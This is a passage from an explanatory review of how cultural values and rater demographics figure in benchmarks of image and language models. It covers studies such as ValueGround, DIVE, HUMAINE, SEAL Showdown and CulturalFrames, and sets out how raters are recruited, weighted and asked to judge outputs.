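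The 82.92% agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the labels were "not supported". The human majority gave that label in 167 of the 240 cases, so a program that always answered "not supported" would have reached 69.6%. The 82.92% figure uses human labels from a review of the cheaper method's list of evidence. When the students instead reviewed evidence that the judges had proposed directly from the pictures, agreement was 80.42%. In that review, the human majority saw support for a side in 97 cases, and the automatic method found 52 of them. A method that misses nearly half of these cases can still detect a strong leaning, but small differences between systems may come from the cases it misses.

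#### One picture or fifty

VisionValueBench uses one picture per system for each version of a prompt, so it can't show how much a system's pictures vary when a user repeats a request. For *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) generated 50 pictures per prompt with each of four models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2 9B, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Their prompts name the value and leave the scene open, as in "a successful person". About 63% of the pictures of success showed a man in a suit at an office desk.

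De Rosa Palmini and colleagues measured variety with an effective number of situations, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of pictures showing each situation. If half the pictures show offices and half show beaches, the effective number is 2. If the split is 90 to 10, it is only 1.2, because the second situation is rare. The models averaged about 3.5. In an earlier cross-cultural study, people listed situations in which each value mattered to them, and their answers gave an effective number of 15.2. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues call this comparison an approximation. People listing situations may well range more widely than they would if they had to draw one typical scene.

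The models can draw other scenes when prompts describe them. For the 20 values whose images varied least, the team added descriptions of missing scenes to the prompts, such as a family celebrating at home. This raised FLUX.2's effective number of visual types, a finer measure than the number of situations, from 3.3 to 18.7. FLUX.2 therefore draws narrow pictures of success by default, but users can change this if they know what to ask for.

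### The same person in different settings

Vision-language models may also make assumptions about the values of people in pictures. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) tested whether these assumptions change with the setting. They used pictures from their dataset *Cultural Counterfactuals* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026), which has nearly 60,000 images in about 10,300 sets.

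For each set of images, an image generator draws a person of a given race, age and gender. An editing model then places that person in real photographs of different settings, such as a church, a mosque and a Hindu temple, or homes at three income levels. Because the person stays the same within a set, differences in a model's answers should come from the setting. The team used real photographs because image generators got the settings wrong, for example by putting Christian crosses on mosques.

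In the value study, the researchers asked six open-weight models what moral, ethical and political values the person held, "based on the depicted religious context" or on the national or socioeconomic context. GPT-5.4 sorted the answers into broad moral categories. The researchers then checked whether the models' rankings of the settings matched survey rankings of the corresponding groups. For example, if poorer respondents value authority more than richer ones, a model that matches the survey should mention authority more often for people in poorer homes.

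In the World Values Survey, people on lower incomes showed more support for authority, such as confidence in the army and police. All six models instead attributed more respect for authority to people in richer homes. Rank correlations with the survey ranged from −0.33 for Molmo-7B to −0.83 for LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen3.6-27B. The exact correlations mean little because there were only three income levels to rank, but the agreement between six different models is harder to dismiss.

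The models' agreement with the survey also varied with the person's race. When models compared homes at different income levels, Gemma-3-12b put pairs of settings in the same order as the survey 85% of the time for Black people but only 19% of the time for Middle Eastern people (chance is 50%). Qwen3.6-27B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-v1.6 also fell below chance for Middle Eastern people. The researchers suggest that these models may associate Middle Eastern people with faith, family and deference whatever their surroundings.

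To see what the pictures contributed, Howard and colleagues replaced them with written descriptions of the setting. The reversed pattern for authority and income weakened but persisted, with the average correlation going from −0.54 to −0.18 in the four models that gave usable answers. The models therefore seem to have learned part of this association from text. The instruction in the question to base the answer on the setting may also contribute.

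Even a model that matched the surveys perfectly would be guessing about an individual from an image of a room. Howard and colleagues say that refusing may be the better response, and Gemma-4-31B refused these questions more than 90% of the time. A benchmark that rewarded agreement with surveys would penalize those refusals.

### Testing the shared assumptions

#### Can a country average stand for people?

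ValueGround turns a country's survey answers into one label by averaging them and choosing the extreme answer nearer to the average. If 60% of people answer 1 on a ten-point scale and 40% answer 10, the average is 4.6, so the label is the answer at 1. A country where everybody answers 4 or 5 could have the same average and get the same label, although its people hardly disagree. ValueGround would also reduce the near-even split among young Malaysians over ethnic privileges to a single label.

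Many of the benchmark's labels rest on narrow margins. When Wang and colleagues rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1, a fifth of them lay within 0.061 of the midpoint. On a yes-or-no question, that would be a split of 56 to 44 or closer. These narrow margins don't explain the fall in accuracy from text to pictures, because models changed their answer between the two versions about as often on the closest fifth of cases (33%) as on the most clear-cut fifth (30%). But they do make the score harder to interpret, since a model can lose a point for choosing the answer that 44% of a country would give.

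A country's average scores can also depend on the survey. Howard and colleagues derived moral scores from the World Values Survey and compared them with scores from a dedicated moral questionnaire in 15 countries. Countries ranked similarly in both on authority, loyalty and sanctity, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.90, but the correlations were negative for care (−0.48), equality and proportionality. The researchers dropped those last three categories because they could not tell a model's error from a mismatch between the surveys.

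#### Do Hofstede's dimensions work for pictures?

Hofstede's dimensions allow broad comparisons, and they gave Lyu and colleagues ready-made questions. But the published country scores are also averages, so they have the same drawback. Some scores also differ little between the countries in the test. On achievement, the United States scores 62 out of 100 and China 66, so a change between American and Chinese settings can't show whether a system has adapted well on that dimension.

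These values are also hard to judge from a still picture, which shows little about people's motives or long-term commitments. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can mean different things in different cultures. A teacher who listens closely to a student may be treating the student as an equal, or may be showing the patience that people expect of a respected elder. In the human check, the reviewers' agreement with the automatic labels, corrected for chance and with 1 as perfect, was 0.68 for indulgence but only 0.32 for power distance, the dimension on which naming China had its largest effect.

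Moving towards a country's score isn't always an improvement. In one example, adding China to a prompt made Nano Banana 2 draw a guest bowing slightly and offering something with both hands to an older man in a Zhongshan suit. This counts as higher power distance, in line with China's score. The image would get the same score whether a Chinese viewer found it respectful and accurate or found it a cliché.

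#### What do AI-made pictures add to the test?

Image generators give designers close control, but their own tendencies also affect the items. ValueGround uses the same comic-style pictures for Kenya, Japan and Mexico. This stops models from recognising a country by its clothes or buildings, but it also means people in some of these countries may not read the scenes as intended. Wang and colleagues did the reviewing themselves, without outside participants. In a check of 36 examples, the four annotators came from China and Germany.

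AI models that help build a test may have an advantage on it. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash planned, edited and criticised ValueGround's pictures and helped screen them, then took the top two places among the six models tested. Pictures that these two could not interpret were less likely to be kept, which may have helped their scores, though they may also simply be the best of the six.

Real photographs don't remove this problem if an AI model selects them. For *Cultural Counterfactuals*, Howard and colleagues kept a photograph only if Qwen2.5-VL-32B could identify its setting. This removed 69% of the photographs of homes, mostly middle- and high-income ones that the model had mistaken for poorer ones. The remaining homes are those whose income level the model could recognize, so the dataset may make the differences between rich and poor look clearer than they are.

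### From leanings to preferences

None of these four designs measures preferences directly, because raters never say which output they prefer. ValueGround tests how well a model predicts a country's survey average. VisionValueBench and the study by De Rosa Palmini and colleagues measure what image models draw by default, and the study of people in different settings measures what vision-language models assume. Direct evidence of preferences is scarce. Lyu and colleagues compare VisionValueBench with 14 other cultural evaluations of image models, and only LIVS, which deals with public spaces, uses people's pairwise preferences. A few others collect human ratings, including CulturalFrames, whose prompts describe social practices in particular countries.

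Designers could still use these items in a preference benchmark. They could show ValueGround's pairs to people in the 13 countries, but they would need to word the question carefully. Asking people which picture is closer to their own view addresses values, while asking which one they would rather receive may bring in taste. Designers could also collect votes on two VisionValueBench pictures that show opposite sides of the same prompt. The finding that a model nearly always draws the listening teacher would be more useful alongside the share of people who want that picture.

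People may also want something that a vote between two pictures can't express. In *Back to the Communities*, a 2025 study that asked community members to evaluate image models, some participants described the usual Western defaults as harmful. Some accepted the need for a default when a prompt is ambiguous, as long as it isn't always Western. Participants suggested that models could answer such prompts with pictures from several cultural settings.

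## Choosing whose judgements count

Benchmark designers find raters in four main ways. They can open the rating to volunteers, hire people trained to apply a written policy, recruit a sample that mirrors a population, or recruit equal numbers from several groups. The right choice depends on what they want to find out.

| Raters | Question their votes can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open volunteers | What do visitors to this site prefer? | Usually nobody knows whom the visitors represent |
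| Trained policy raters | Does this output break a written rule? | The rules may overlook harms that other people see |
| A sample that mirrors a population | What would this population choose? | Small groups have few raters |
| Equal numbers from each group | Do these groups differ, and on which items? | The raw average describes no real population |

Policy raters are the right people to ask whether a picture contains nudity that a company forbids. But their training gives them no special authority on which of two wedding dinners is more appealing, because no rule settles that.

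Choosing between a mirrored sample and equal groups is harder. In a mirrored sample of 200 people, a group that makes up 5% of the population has ten members, too few to show reliably how its preferences differ. Equal groups solve this problem but distort the overall result. Suppose 80% of younger raters and 40% of older raters prefer wedding picture A. With equal numbers of each, A gets 60% of the votes, but if only 30% of the population is young, the correct figure is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%.

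Statisticians call this correction post-stratification. It lets designers recruit equal groups and still estimate a population's view, but it only corrects for attributes they recorded. If older people who sign up for online studies like technology more than other older people do, weighting by age won't remove that bias.

### DIVE: equal groups for judging images

For the DIVE dataset, Rastogi and colleagues asked groups of nearly equal size about harm in images. They divided raters by two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities, which made 30 groups, such as Black women of Generation Z (aged 18 to 27). They recruited 23 to 25 people for each group through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. After they excluded careless raters, 637 people and 31,980 ratings remained. Each person rated about 50 pairs of prompts and images, and people from at least 20 of the 30 groups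 rated each pair.

The 1,000 pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find harmless-sounding prompts that made image models such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E produce harmful pictures. Each pair already had six verdicts, one from the participant who had submitted it as unsafe and five from policy raters. Within each combination of harm and topic, the team first took the pairs with three "unsafe" verdicts, then those with two, then four, and so on. The final set has 450 pairs about bias, 300 with sexually explicit imagery and 250 with violence. Because evenly split pairs soon ran out, only 165 of the 1,000 had three verdicts on each side. In 366, only the submitter had called the picture unsafe.

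Raters scored harm from 0 to 4. Their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.24 out of a possible 1. This is low but unsurprising, because the team chose items that were open to dispute.

The pool is less diverse than its 30 groups might suggest. All its members lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education, and had agreed to see harmful content. The ethnic categories are also broad. The "East Asian" group included people whom Prolific lists as Middle Eastern, and the "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians.

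#### How far the groups differed

Ethnicity made the largest difference. Among raters of the same age group and gender who judged pictures about the same topic, a Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a White rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The average scores were 1.20 for Black raters and 0.77 for White raters. Women gave higher scores than men with probability 0.55. For the two age groups that differed most, Generation Z and Generation X (44 and over), the probability was only 0.503.

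Those probabilities mean that the groups' scores overlap heavily. Someone who knew only that one rater was Black and the other White would do little better than chance at guessing which of them found a picture more harmful. The gap still affects a benchmark that averages many scores, because a pool of White raters would report less harm than a pool of Black raters on the same pictures.

#### Do narrower groups agree more?

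To find out whether members of a group share a view, Rastogi and colleagues used a group association index:

index = agreement among the group's members / agreement between members and everyone else

For Black raters from Generation Z, agreement was 0.3259 within the group and 0.2353 with other raters. The index is 0.3259 / 0.2353, or about 1.38. A value above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

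| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Black, Generation Z | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black, Millennial (28 to 43) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| Black, Generation X | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| Latinx, Generation X | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| East Asian, Generation X | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

A benchmark that recorded only ethnicity would therefore have missed how much closer younger Black raters were to one another than older Black raters were. But narrower groups are not always more cohesive. Eight of the 31 combinations of two attributes in DIVE's tables have an index below 1. Only two of the 31, Black Generation Z and Black Millennial raters, remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Combinations of age and gender added almost nothing.

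Rastogi and colleagues also describe groups defined by all three attributes as more cohesive, but the values they publish are for groups defined by only two. Each of the 30 three-attribute groups usually contributed a single rating per pair, which makes agreement within a group almost impossible to measure.

#### What a small pool can miss

Safety teams often collect only three to five ratings per picture. To see what such teams would miss, the researchers ran 100 rounds, each time drawing five ratings of each picture from one group and five from everyone else. They counted a picture if, in at least half of the rounds, the group's average rating was unsafe and everyone else's was safe.

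South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 bias pictures, or about 6%, that the rest of the pool passed. White raters passed 17 that the others flagged. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 pictures that men passed. Most pictures would therefore get the same verdict whichever group rated them, and a team with a small budget could use its extra raters only for the bias pictures.

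The researchers also compared the pool's ratings with the policy raters' majority verdict and with two automatic safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2. All three labelled 307 of the 450 bias pictures safe (68%), compared with 38% of the explicit pictures and 35% of the violent ones. All three missed many bias cases when measured against the diverse raters' most common score.

These results don't show how often policy raters miss bias in general, because the team partly selected for pictures on which policy raters disagreed with the submitter. A majority of policy raters called 24% of DIVE's pictures unsafe, but about 53% of those in the full Adversarial Nibbler collection. The comparison also used the higher of each person's two scores, so a picture could count as harmful because raters expected it to upset somebody else.

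#### AI raters with a demographic label

Rastogi and colleagues then asked a small multimodal model, a version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters, to rate the same pictures. When the prompt included no demographic details, the model's scores had almost no rank correlation with people's scores (0.024). When they prompted the model to take the perspective of a particular group, such as Asian women of Generation X, the correlation rose to about 0.23. Adding examples of human ratings made no consistent difference.

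Even at 0.23, the model is a poor replacement for the people it imitates, and the demographic details may not have caused that rise. The prompt that included them also defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, while the prompt without them gave the range but not its meaning. A fair comparison would explain the scale in both prompts. It would also check whether the model matches Black raters' scores better when it is told to rate as a Black person than when it is told to rate as a White person.

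### HUMAINE: recruiting groups, then weighting them

Prolific itself has run a much larger study, called HUMAINE, with text models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports how 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models. Participants chose their own topics and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on each of four qualities.

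The team recruited for 22 groups, or strata: three age bands in each country, four ethnic categories in each, and supporters of three political groupings in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. Unlike DIVE's 30 groups, these overlap, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three strata and could take part once for each. The team collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each stratum.

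#### Separating age from politics

If that participant prefers model X, the reason could be age, ethnicity, politics or none of them. Petrova and colleagues separate these influences with an extended Bradley–Terry model, which adds group adjustments and ties to the usual strength scores. The advantage of model X over model Y for a given rater is

η = (θ_X − θ_Y) + (u_X − u_Y) / √3

Here θ is a model's baseline skill, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The chances of each result are

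- X wins: e^η / Z
- tie: ν / Z
- Y wins: e^(−η) / Z

where ν reflects how often people declare ties and Z is the sum of the three numerators.

If X's baseline skill is 0.2 higher than Y's and ν is 0.2, X wins about 55% of the time and loses 37% for a rater whose groups have no leaning. For a rater whose groups favour Y by 0.5 in total, X's advantage becomes 0.2 − 0.5/√3, or about −0.09, so X wins 41% of the time and loses 49%.

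With 28 models and so many groups, some adjustments would look large by chance. The statistical model therefore uses all the age groups together to estimate how much age matters, does the same for ethnicity and politics, and shrinks adjustments towards zero where the data show no consistent pattern. The team then weights the adjustments by census figures to estimate the ranking for each country's population.

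HUMAINE's formula adds separate adjustments for age and ethnicity, so it assumes that being young shifts a Black rater's preferences by the same amount as a White rater's. It has no term for combined effects of this kind, although DIVE's clearest result about cohesion was one.

#### Age divided people most

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The order of the other models depended on who was voting. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium 2506 ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom.

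Older participants also declared ties more often, in 12.5% of overall votes among those aged 55 and over, compared with 9.7% among those aged 18 to 34. A benchmark that discards ties would therefore discard a slightly larger share of older participants' votes.

Different tastes are only one possible explanation for the age gap. Participants chose what to talk about, so older and younger people may have tested the models on different tasks. Many lower-ranked models were also too close to separate statistically, so small errors can easily move them by a few places. Such errors affect the results for ethnicity and politics too, so the finding that age mattered most is more secure than the figure of 2.8.

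Conversation topics also limited what people could judge. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of votes were ties, compared with 10% when people chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest this is because these issues never came up in most chats. The project's launch post, *HUMAINE* (2025), acknowledged that demographic differences had not fundamentally changed the top of the ranking. That ranking is now out of date, since the leaderboard had 54 models by July 2026, according to Bhatia's *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (2026).

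HUMAINE's approach would work for images, with pictures in place of chats, but its findings may not hold for them. In DIVE, age mattered least and ethnicity most. The two studies differ in what people judged and in the kind of model, so they don't show which attribute would matter most for, say, preferences between wedding pictures.

### Showdown: volunteers with known backgrounds

SEAL Showdown, run by the data-labelling company Scale AI, falls between open voting and planned recruitment. It ranks language models by the votes of the company's own contributors, who use a chat application with many models. The application sometimes offers to show a second, unnamed model's answer beside the current one, and users can decline before seeing either answer. A product manager told Bloomberg, in *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), that participation is unpaid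 and that contributors in more than 100 countries value free access to expensive models.

Because Scale knows who these people are, it can offer separate rankings by country, education, age and language, with profession added later, which Arena can't do. It also verifies its users and allows each only one account.

Dividing the votes this way doesn't make the voters typical of their countries or age groups. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that 88.6% of users had a college degree, the median age was 31, and only 7.4% were 55 or older. Asia accounted for 32.3% of users and Africa for 8.6%. A ranking for older people therefore comes from a small set of people who already work with an AI company, and they may differ from others their age in ways that weighting by age and education can't correct. HUMAINE's paid participants had also signed up to a platform, but Prolific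 recruited a planned number from each age group.

Profession is Showdown's most distinctive addition. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort users into 12 professional categories by the latest job title on their résumés. Across 108,176 comparisons, adding profession to the ranking formula improved its fit by more than chance would explain, even after they accounted for each prompt's topic. In 32,535 comparisons on coding, software engineers rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 higher than other users did.

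With so many votes, even a slight difference can be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show how much profession matters. The engineers may have a different preference because they value different things in an answer, or because they gave the models different work. Gu and colleagues found that technology professionals ask more about deploying and securing software, while other people ask more about spreadsheets and building AI models. In either case, a company choosing a coding assistant has good reason to look at the engineers' ranking.

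### Do demographic groups stand for viewpoints?

All these designs use attributes such as age or ethnicity as a stand-in for how people see things. Critics object that the stand-in is weak, and that treating someone as a typical member of a group is stereotyping. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, calls the underlying mistake of applying a group's average to its individual members the "ecological fallacy". It finds that group identity matters more in socially charged tasks than in ones such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. If the same holds for pictures, ethnicity might help explain votes on who should speak at a wedding but not votes on whether the light looks natural.

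The strongest evidence for the objection comes from Prolific, which makes HUMAINE. *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge. That figure concerns how people reach a verdict, such as whether they weigh every quality or let one decide, rather than which model they choose. Prolific nonetheless concludes that nobody can predict a person's vote from their age or country.

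In the same data, groups rank models differently. DeepSeek models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom, while Claude Opus and GPT chat models rank three to four places lower.

Both findings can be true. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group prefer picture A. Group membership then explains 1% of the variation in individual votes (0.05² / 0.25), and anyone guessing a person's vote from it would be wrong 45% of the time. But with thousands of votes from each group, the ten-point gap would be clear, and A would win in one group and lose in the other.

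In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide each judgement into a baseline that everyone shares, a shift associated with the rater's demographic profile, and a personal remainder. Averaging over many people shrinks the remainder but keeps the shift, so the result still depends on which groups the raters come from. In three datasets of text ratings, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation between raters of the same item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%.

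They also tested whether demographic details help language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, predict those ratings. For individuals, the details raised average accuracy from 58.7% to at most 58.9%. For the average judgement of all raters, the details cut the squared error from 0.191 to as little as 0.128. Some of that gain came from better estimates of the shared baseline, not from group differences.

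#### What DIVE adds to the argument

Some raters in DIVE give higher harm scores than others across all pictures. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found that age, gender and ethnicity accounted for only 8.9% of this variation between raters, though this was more than in most of the seven other datasets they examined.

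The objection that groups predict individuals poorly also holds for DIVE's narrower groups. Agreement among Black raters of Generation Z, the most cohesive group, was only 0.33, so any one of them would be a poor guide to the others' judgements. But a benchmark designer has a different task, which is to assemble a pool that includes people who might see a problem. DIVE's groups were useful for this, since each of three ethnic groups noticed about two dozen biased pictures that five other raters would probably have passed.

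The usual attributes can also leave out something important, such as the values common in a rater's country. Saakyan and colleagues used the World Values Survey to group countries into four quadrants, based on whether they lean towards traditional or secular values and towards survival or self-expression. They then looked for items that raters from exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. In DIVE, 123 of 887 usable pictures (13.9%) fit this description, 85 of them because of raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries. Many of these classifications are uncertain, because a quadrant needed only three raters to count. With a stricter threshold, the share of such items across the datasets fell from roughly 10% to about 3%.

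Cultural background did not improve predictions in DIVE once the researchers accounted for age, gender and ethnicity, but it did in six of the other seven datasets. DIVE may be a weak test of cultural differences because all its raters lived in just two countries. In CulturalFrames, a set of generated images with raters from more than ten countries, cultural zone explained 18.4% of the variation between raters. Raters from each culture saw a different set of images, so this figure may partly reflect differences between the images.

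Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting people by cultural background as well as by the usual attributes. If no better measure of background is available, they recommend using the country where someone was born or has lived longest. Current residence can be misleading because a recent immigrant may not share the new country's outlook. They acknowledge that four quadrants are crude and group together countries with very different cultures.

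However, each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Adding four cultural quadrants to DIVE's design would turn 30 groups into 120. Designers therefore have to choose the attributes most likely to matter for their own items, and the usual list leaves out some obvious ones. DIVE, HUMAINE and Showdown do not recruit by disability, though blind and sighted people may differ far more in what they need from an image description than 25-year-olds and 50-year-olds do.

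### Grouping people by values instead

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tries to describe directly what raters care about. An AI model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short profile of the values behind them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model uses this profile to predict the person's other ratings. The study used six text datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the best profiles, and a version of Gemma 2 made the predictions.

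Profiles predicted ratings better than demographics did in four of the five datasets that recorded demographics. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology were already highly informative. In the four largest datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings they summarised.

Researchers can also use the profiles to define groups. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues sorted raters of chatbot safety into two clusters, one more tolerant of offensive language and the other more sensitive to possible harm. These clusters predicted ratings better than the rater's country did. When the researchers used four clusters, each contained a similar mix of ages, genders and ethnicities, so recruiting a balanced sample by those attributes would not have revealed the division. In the political survey, by contrast, the clusters largely separated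 liberals from conservatives.

Profiles have one advantage in this comparison, because the AI model writes them from a person's answers to the same kind of question that it later has to predict. Designers can find out a person's age before that person rates anything, but they can't recruit by profile unless they first ask people to rate some practice items. Prolific instead groups people by their style of judging, and win rates for some pairs of models differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles. This approach has the same drawback, because the company works out a person's style from the vote itself.

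Evidence from simulated people is consistent with the study of profiles. *ExpertIVS* (2026), which uses language models to imitate World Values Survey respondents, found that detailed accounts of someone's values made demographic details largely redundant. The models could not reliably infer demographic details from values alone, and the share they recovered ranged from 39.5% for Kenyans to 59.2% for Britons.

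A person may not want an AI model to write a profile of their supposed values, and the profile may be wrong, since several different values could explain the same ratings. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues suggest letting people write or correct their own profiles, which would also give them a say in how a benchmark represents them. The researchers still recommend collecting demographics to check whether a system serves some groups worse than others, and combining profiles with demographics generally gave the best predictions.

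None of this work on profiles used pictures, and Rastogi and colleagues name such work as a next step for DIVE. A designer could try this approach on the wedding dinner by recruiting equal groups, having everyone rate about 20 practice scenes, and checking whether the people who choose picture B share an age, an ethnicity or a view about who should speak.

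## Asking people what they prefer

After recruiting raters, designers have to decide what to ask them. The ten people looking at the two pictures of wedding dinners could vote for the better one, score each out of five, or say which feels more like a family occasion. They could also write down their reasons. Before showing them any pictures, designers could survey them about what they generally want from a picture of a wedding.

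| Format | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise vote | Which output the rater likes better | Whether either output is any good, and how strongly the rater feels |
| Rating scale | How good each output seems by itself | Comparability, since one person's 4 may be another's 3 |
| Judgement on one criterion | Whether an output has a particular quality | How much that quality matters to the rater |
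| Free-text reason | What the rater noticed | Easy counting, and any reasons the rater can't put into words |
| Stated preference in a survey | What people believe they want in general | What they choose when they see real outputs |

Votes are the easiest to give. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) notes that people tend to compare images more consistently than they score them. But an image can win just because the other one is worse. If the guests in both wedding pictures have six fingers, one picture still wins unless raters can choose "both bad". A model's result also depends on which models it was tested against, so results from different years are hard to compare. The researchers therefore chose ratings, though they accepted that ratings are harder to give and noisier.

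### How the question changes the answer

In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the same images in four ways. Raters scored how well a picture matched its prompt, marked which words of the prompt it got right, answered yes-or-no questions about it, or chose between two models' pictures. The comparison of these formats is still useful, although the four text-to-image models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Muse and a version of Imagen) are now old.

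On prompts drawn from existing datasets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second on the rating scale, scoring 0.67 to SDXL's 0.68. It came last on the yes-or-no questions, scoring 0.76, while the others scored 0.83 to 0.86. The three formats in which people judge one picture at a time predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70% of the time.

Raters agreed most when they marked words or answered yes-or-no questions, and less when they made side-by-side comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was below 0.5 in six of the 12 comparisons between models.

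Prompts on which raters disagree can be useful in a preference benchmark. The formats ranked the models more consistently once Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which raters agreed. The other prompts included "a futuristic sculpture", which people imagine differently, and one about a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that many raters may not know. Prompts like these would be worth keeping in a benchmark of cultural differences.

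Asking about one criterion at a time can show why a model wins. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues had people vote on an overall winner and on four qualities chosen through a pilot study. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style, so a single ranking would serve some users badly. DIVE's raters similarly answered separate questions about harm to themselves and harm to others. But the material has to give raters something to judge, and most HUMAINE votes on trust, ethics and safety were ties.

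Sometimes people can't give a useful answer unless the question names the criterion. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), experts compared two sets of images and said which was more varied. With four images per set, they gave the intended answer 30% of the time when the question named no attribute, and 82.5% when it named one, such as the colour of apples. With eight images per set, naming the attribute raised accuracy from 26.7% to 53.3%, and it rose to 77.9% when the experts first counted the variations in each set.

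This small test used ten pairs of concepts and attributes, and the low scores don't mean the experts judged badly. Some sets showed different objects with the same attribute, such as a red apple and a red car. Someone who didn't know the question was about colour could reasonably call such a set varied.

### CulturalFrames: what local viewers expect

In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) designed a rating form that separates what the prompt states from what a local viewer would expect. For "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", that viewer would also expect a sacred fire and a priest, so an image without them can match every word of the prompt and still look wrong.

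The team started with descriptions of customs in the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource, and used GPT-4o to turn these into short prompts. The descriptions covered family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates. The team kept a prompt if at least two of three local people said it described something they would see in their culture and fitted their values. This left 983 prompts, between 90 and 110 for each of ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa.

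Four text-to-image models (GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev) each generated one picture per prompt. Imagen 3's filters blocked 290 prompts, mainly because of a policy against depicting children. The missing pictures are a serious gap in a benchmark that covers family life. The final set has 3,637 pictures.

The team recruited between 25 and 83 raters per country through Prolific. Raters had to be nationals who were born in the country, spent most of their childhood there and still lived there, although the team relaxed the last condition for China. Three people rated each picture, which gave 10,911 ratings. The form had five steps:

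1. Score how well the picture matches the prompt: 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. If the score is below 1, say whether the fault lies in something stated, something unstated or both. Mark the words at fault and explain the problem.
3. Say whether the picture stereotypes your culture and, if so, how.
4. Score the image quality, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and note any distortions or anything that looks unnatural.
5. Give an overall score from 1 to 5.

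#### What the raters found

In 44% of ratings, raters gave the picture less than full marks for matching the prompt. They blamed only elements stated in the prompt in 50.3% of these cases, only unstated elements in 31.2%, and both in 17.9%. Stated elements were therefore involved in 68% of these cases (about 30% of all ratings) and unstated ones in 49% (about 22% of all ratings).

The 44% includes partial matches, where the picture showed most of the scene correctly. Some of the failures have little to do with culture. For "Casual hug between German friends at a cafe", raters complained that they couldn't see a hug. One added that beer isn't typical for a café, which is the kind of local knowledge the form was meant to collect.

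About two-thirds of complaints from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil mentioned stated elements, compared with about half from India, China and South Africa and only a third from Japan and Iran. Raters in Japan and Iran more often complained that a ritual, the right clothes or a local setting was missing. Nayak and colleagues conclude that models fail on unstated expectations more often in Asia and the Middle East. The shares alone don't prove this, because if models made few mistakes on stated elements for a country, the share of complaints about unstated ones would also be high.

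GPT-Image matched prompts best, with an average score of 0.85, followed by Imagen 3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.66) and FLUX.1-dev (0.63). Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-Image-2 and FLUX.2, so these scores are out of date. Raters found stereotypes in 10% to 16% of each model's pictures. They saw only one picture per prompt, so they may have missed stereotypes that appear only when a model repeats the same image of their culture across many pictures.

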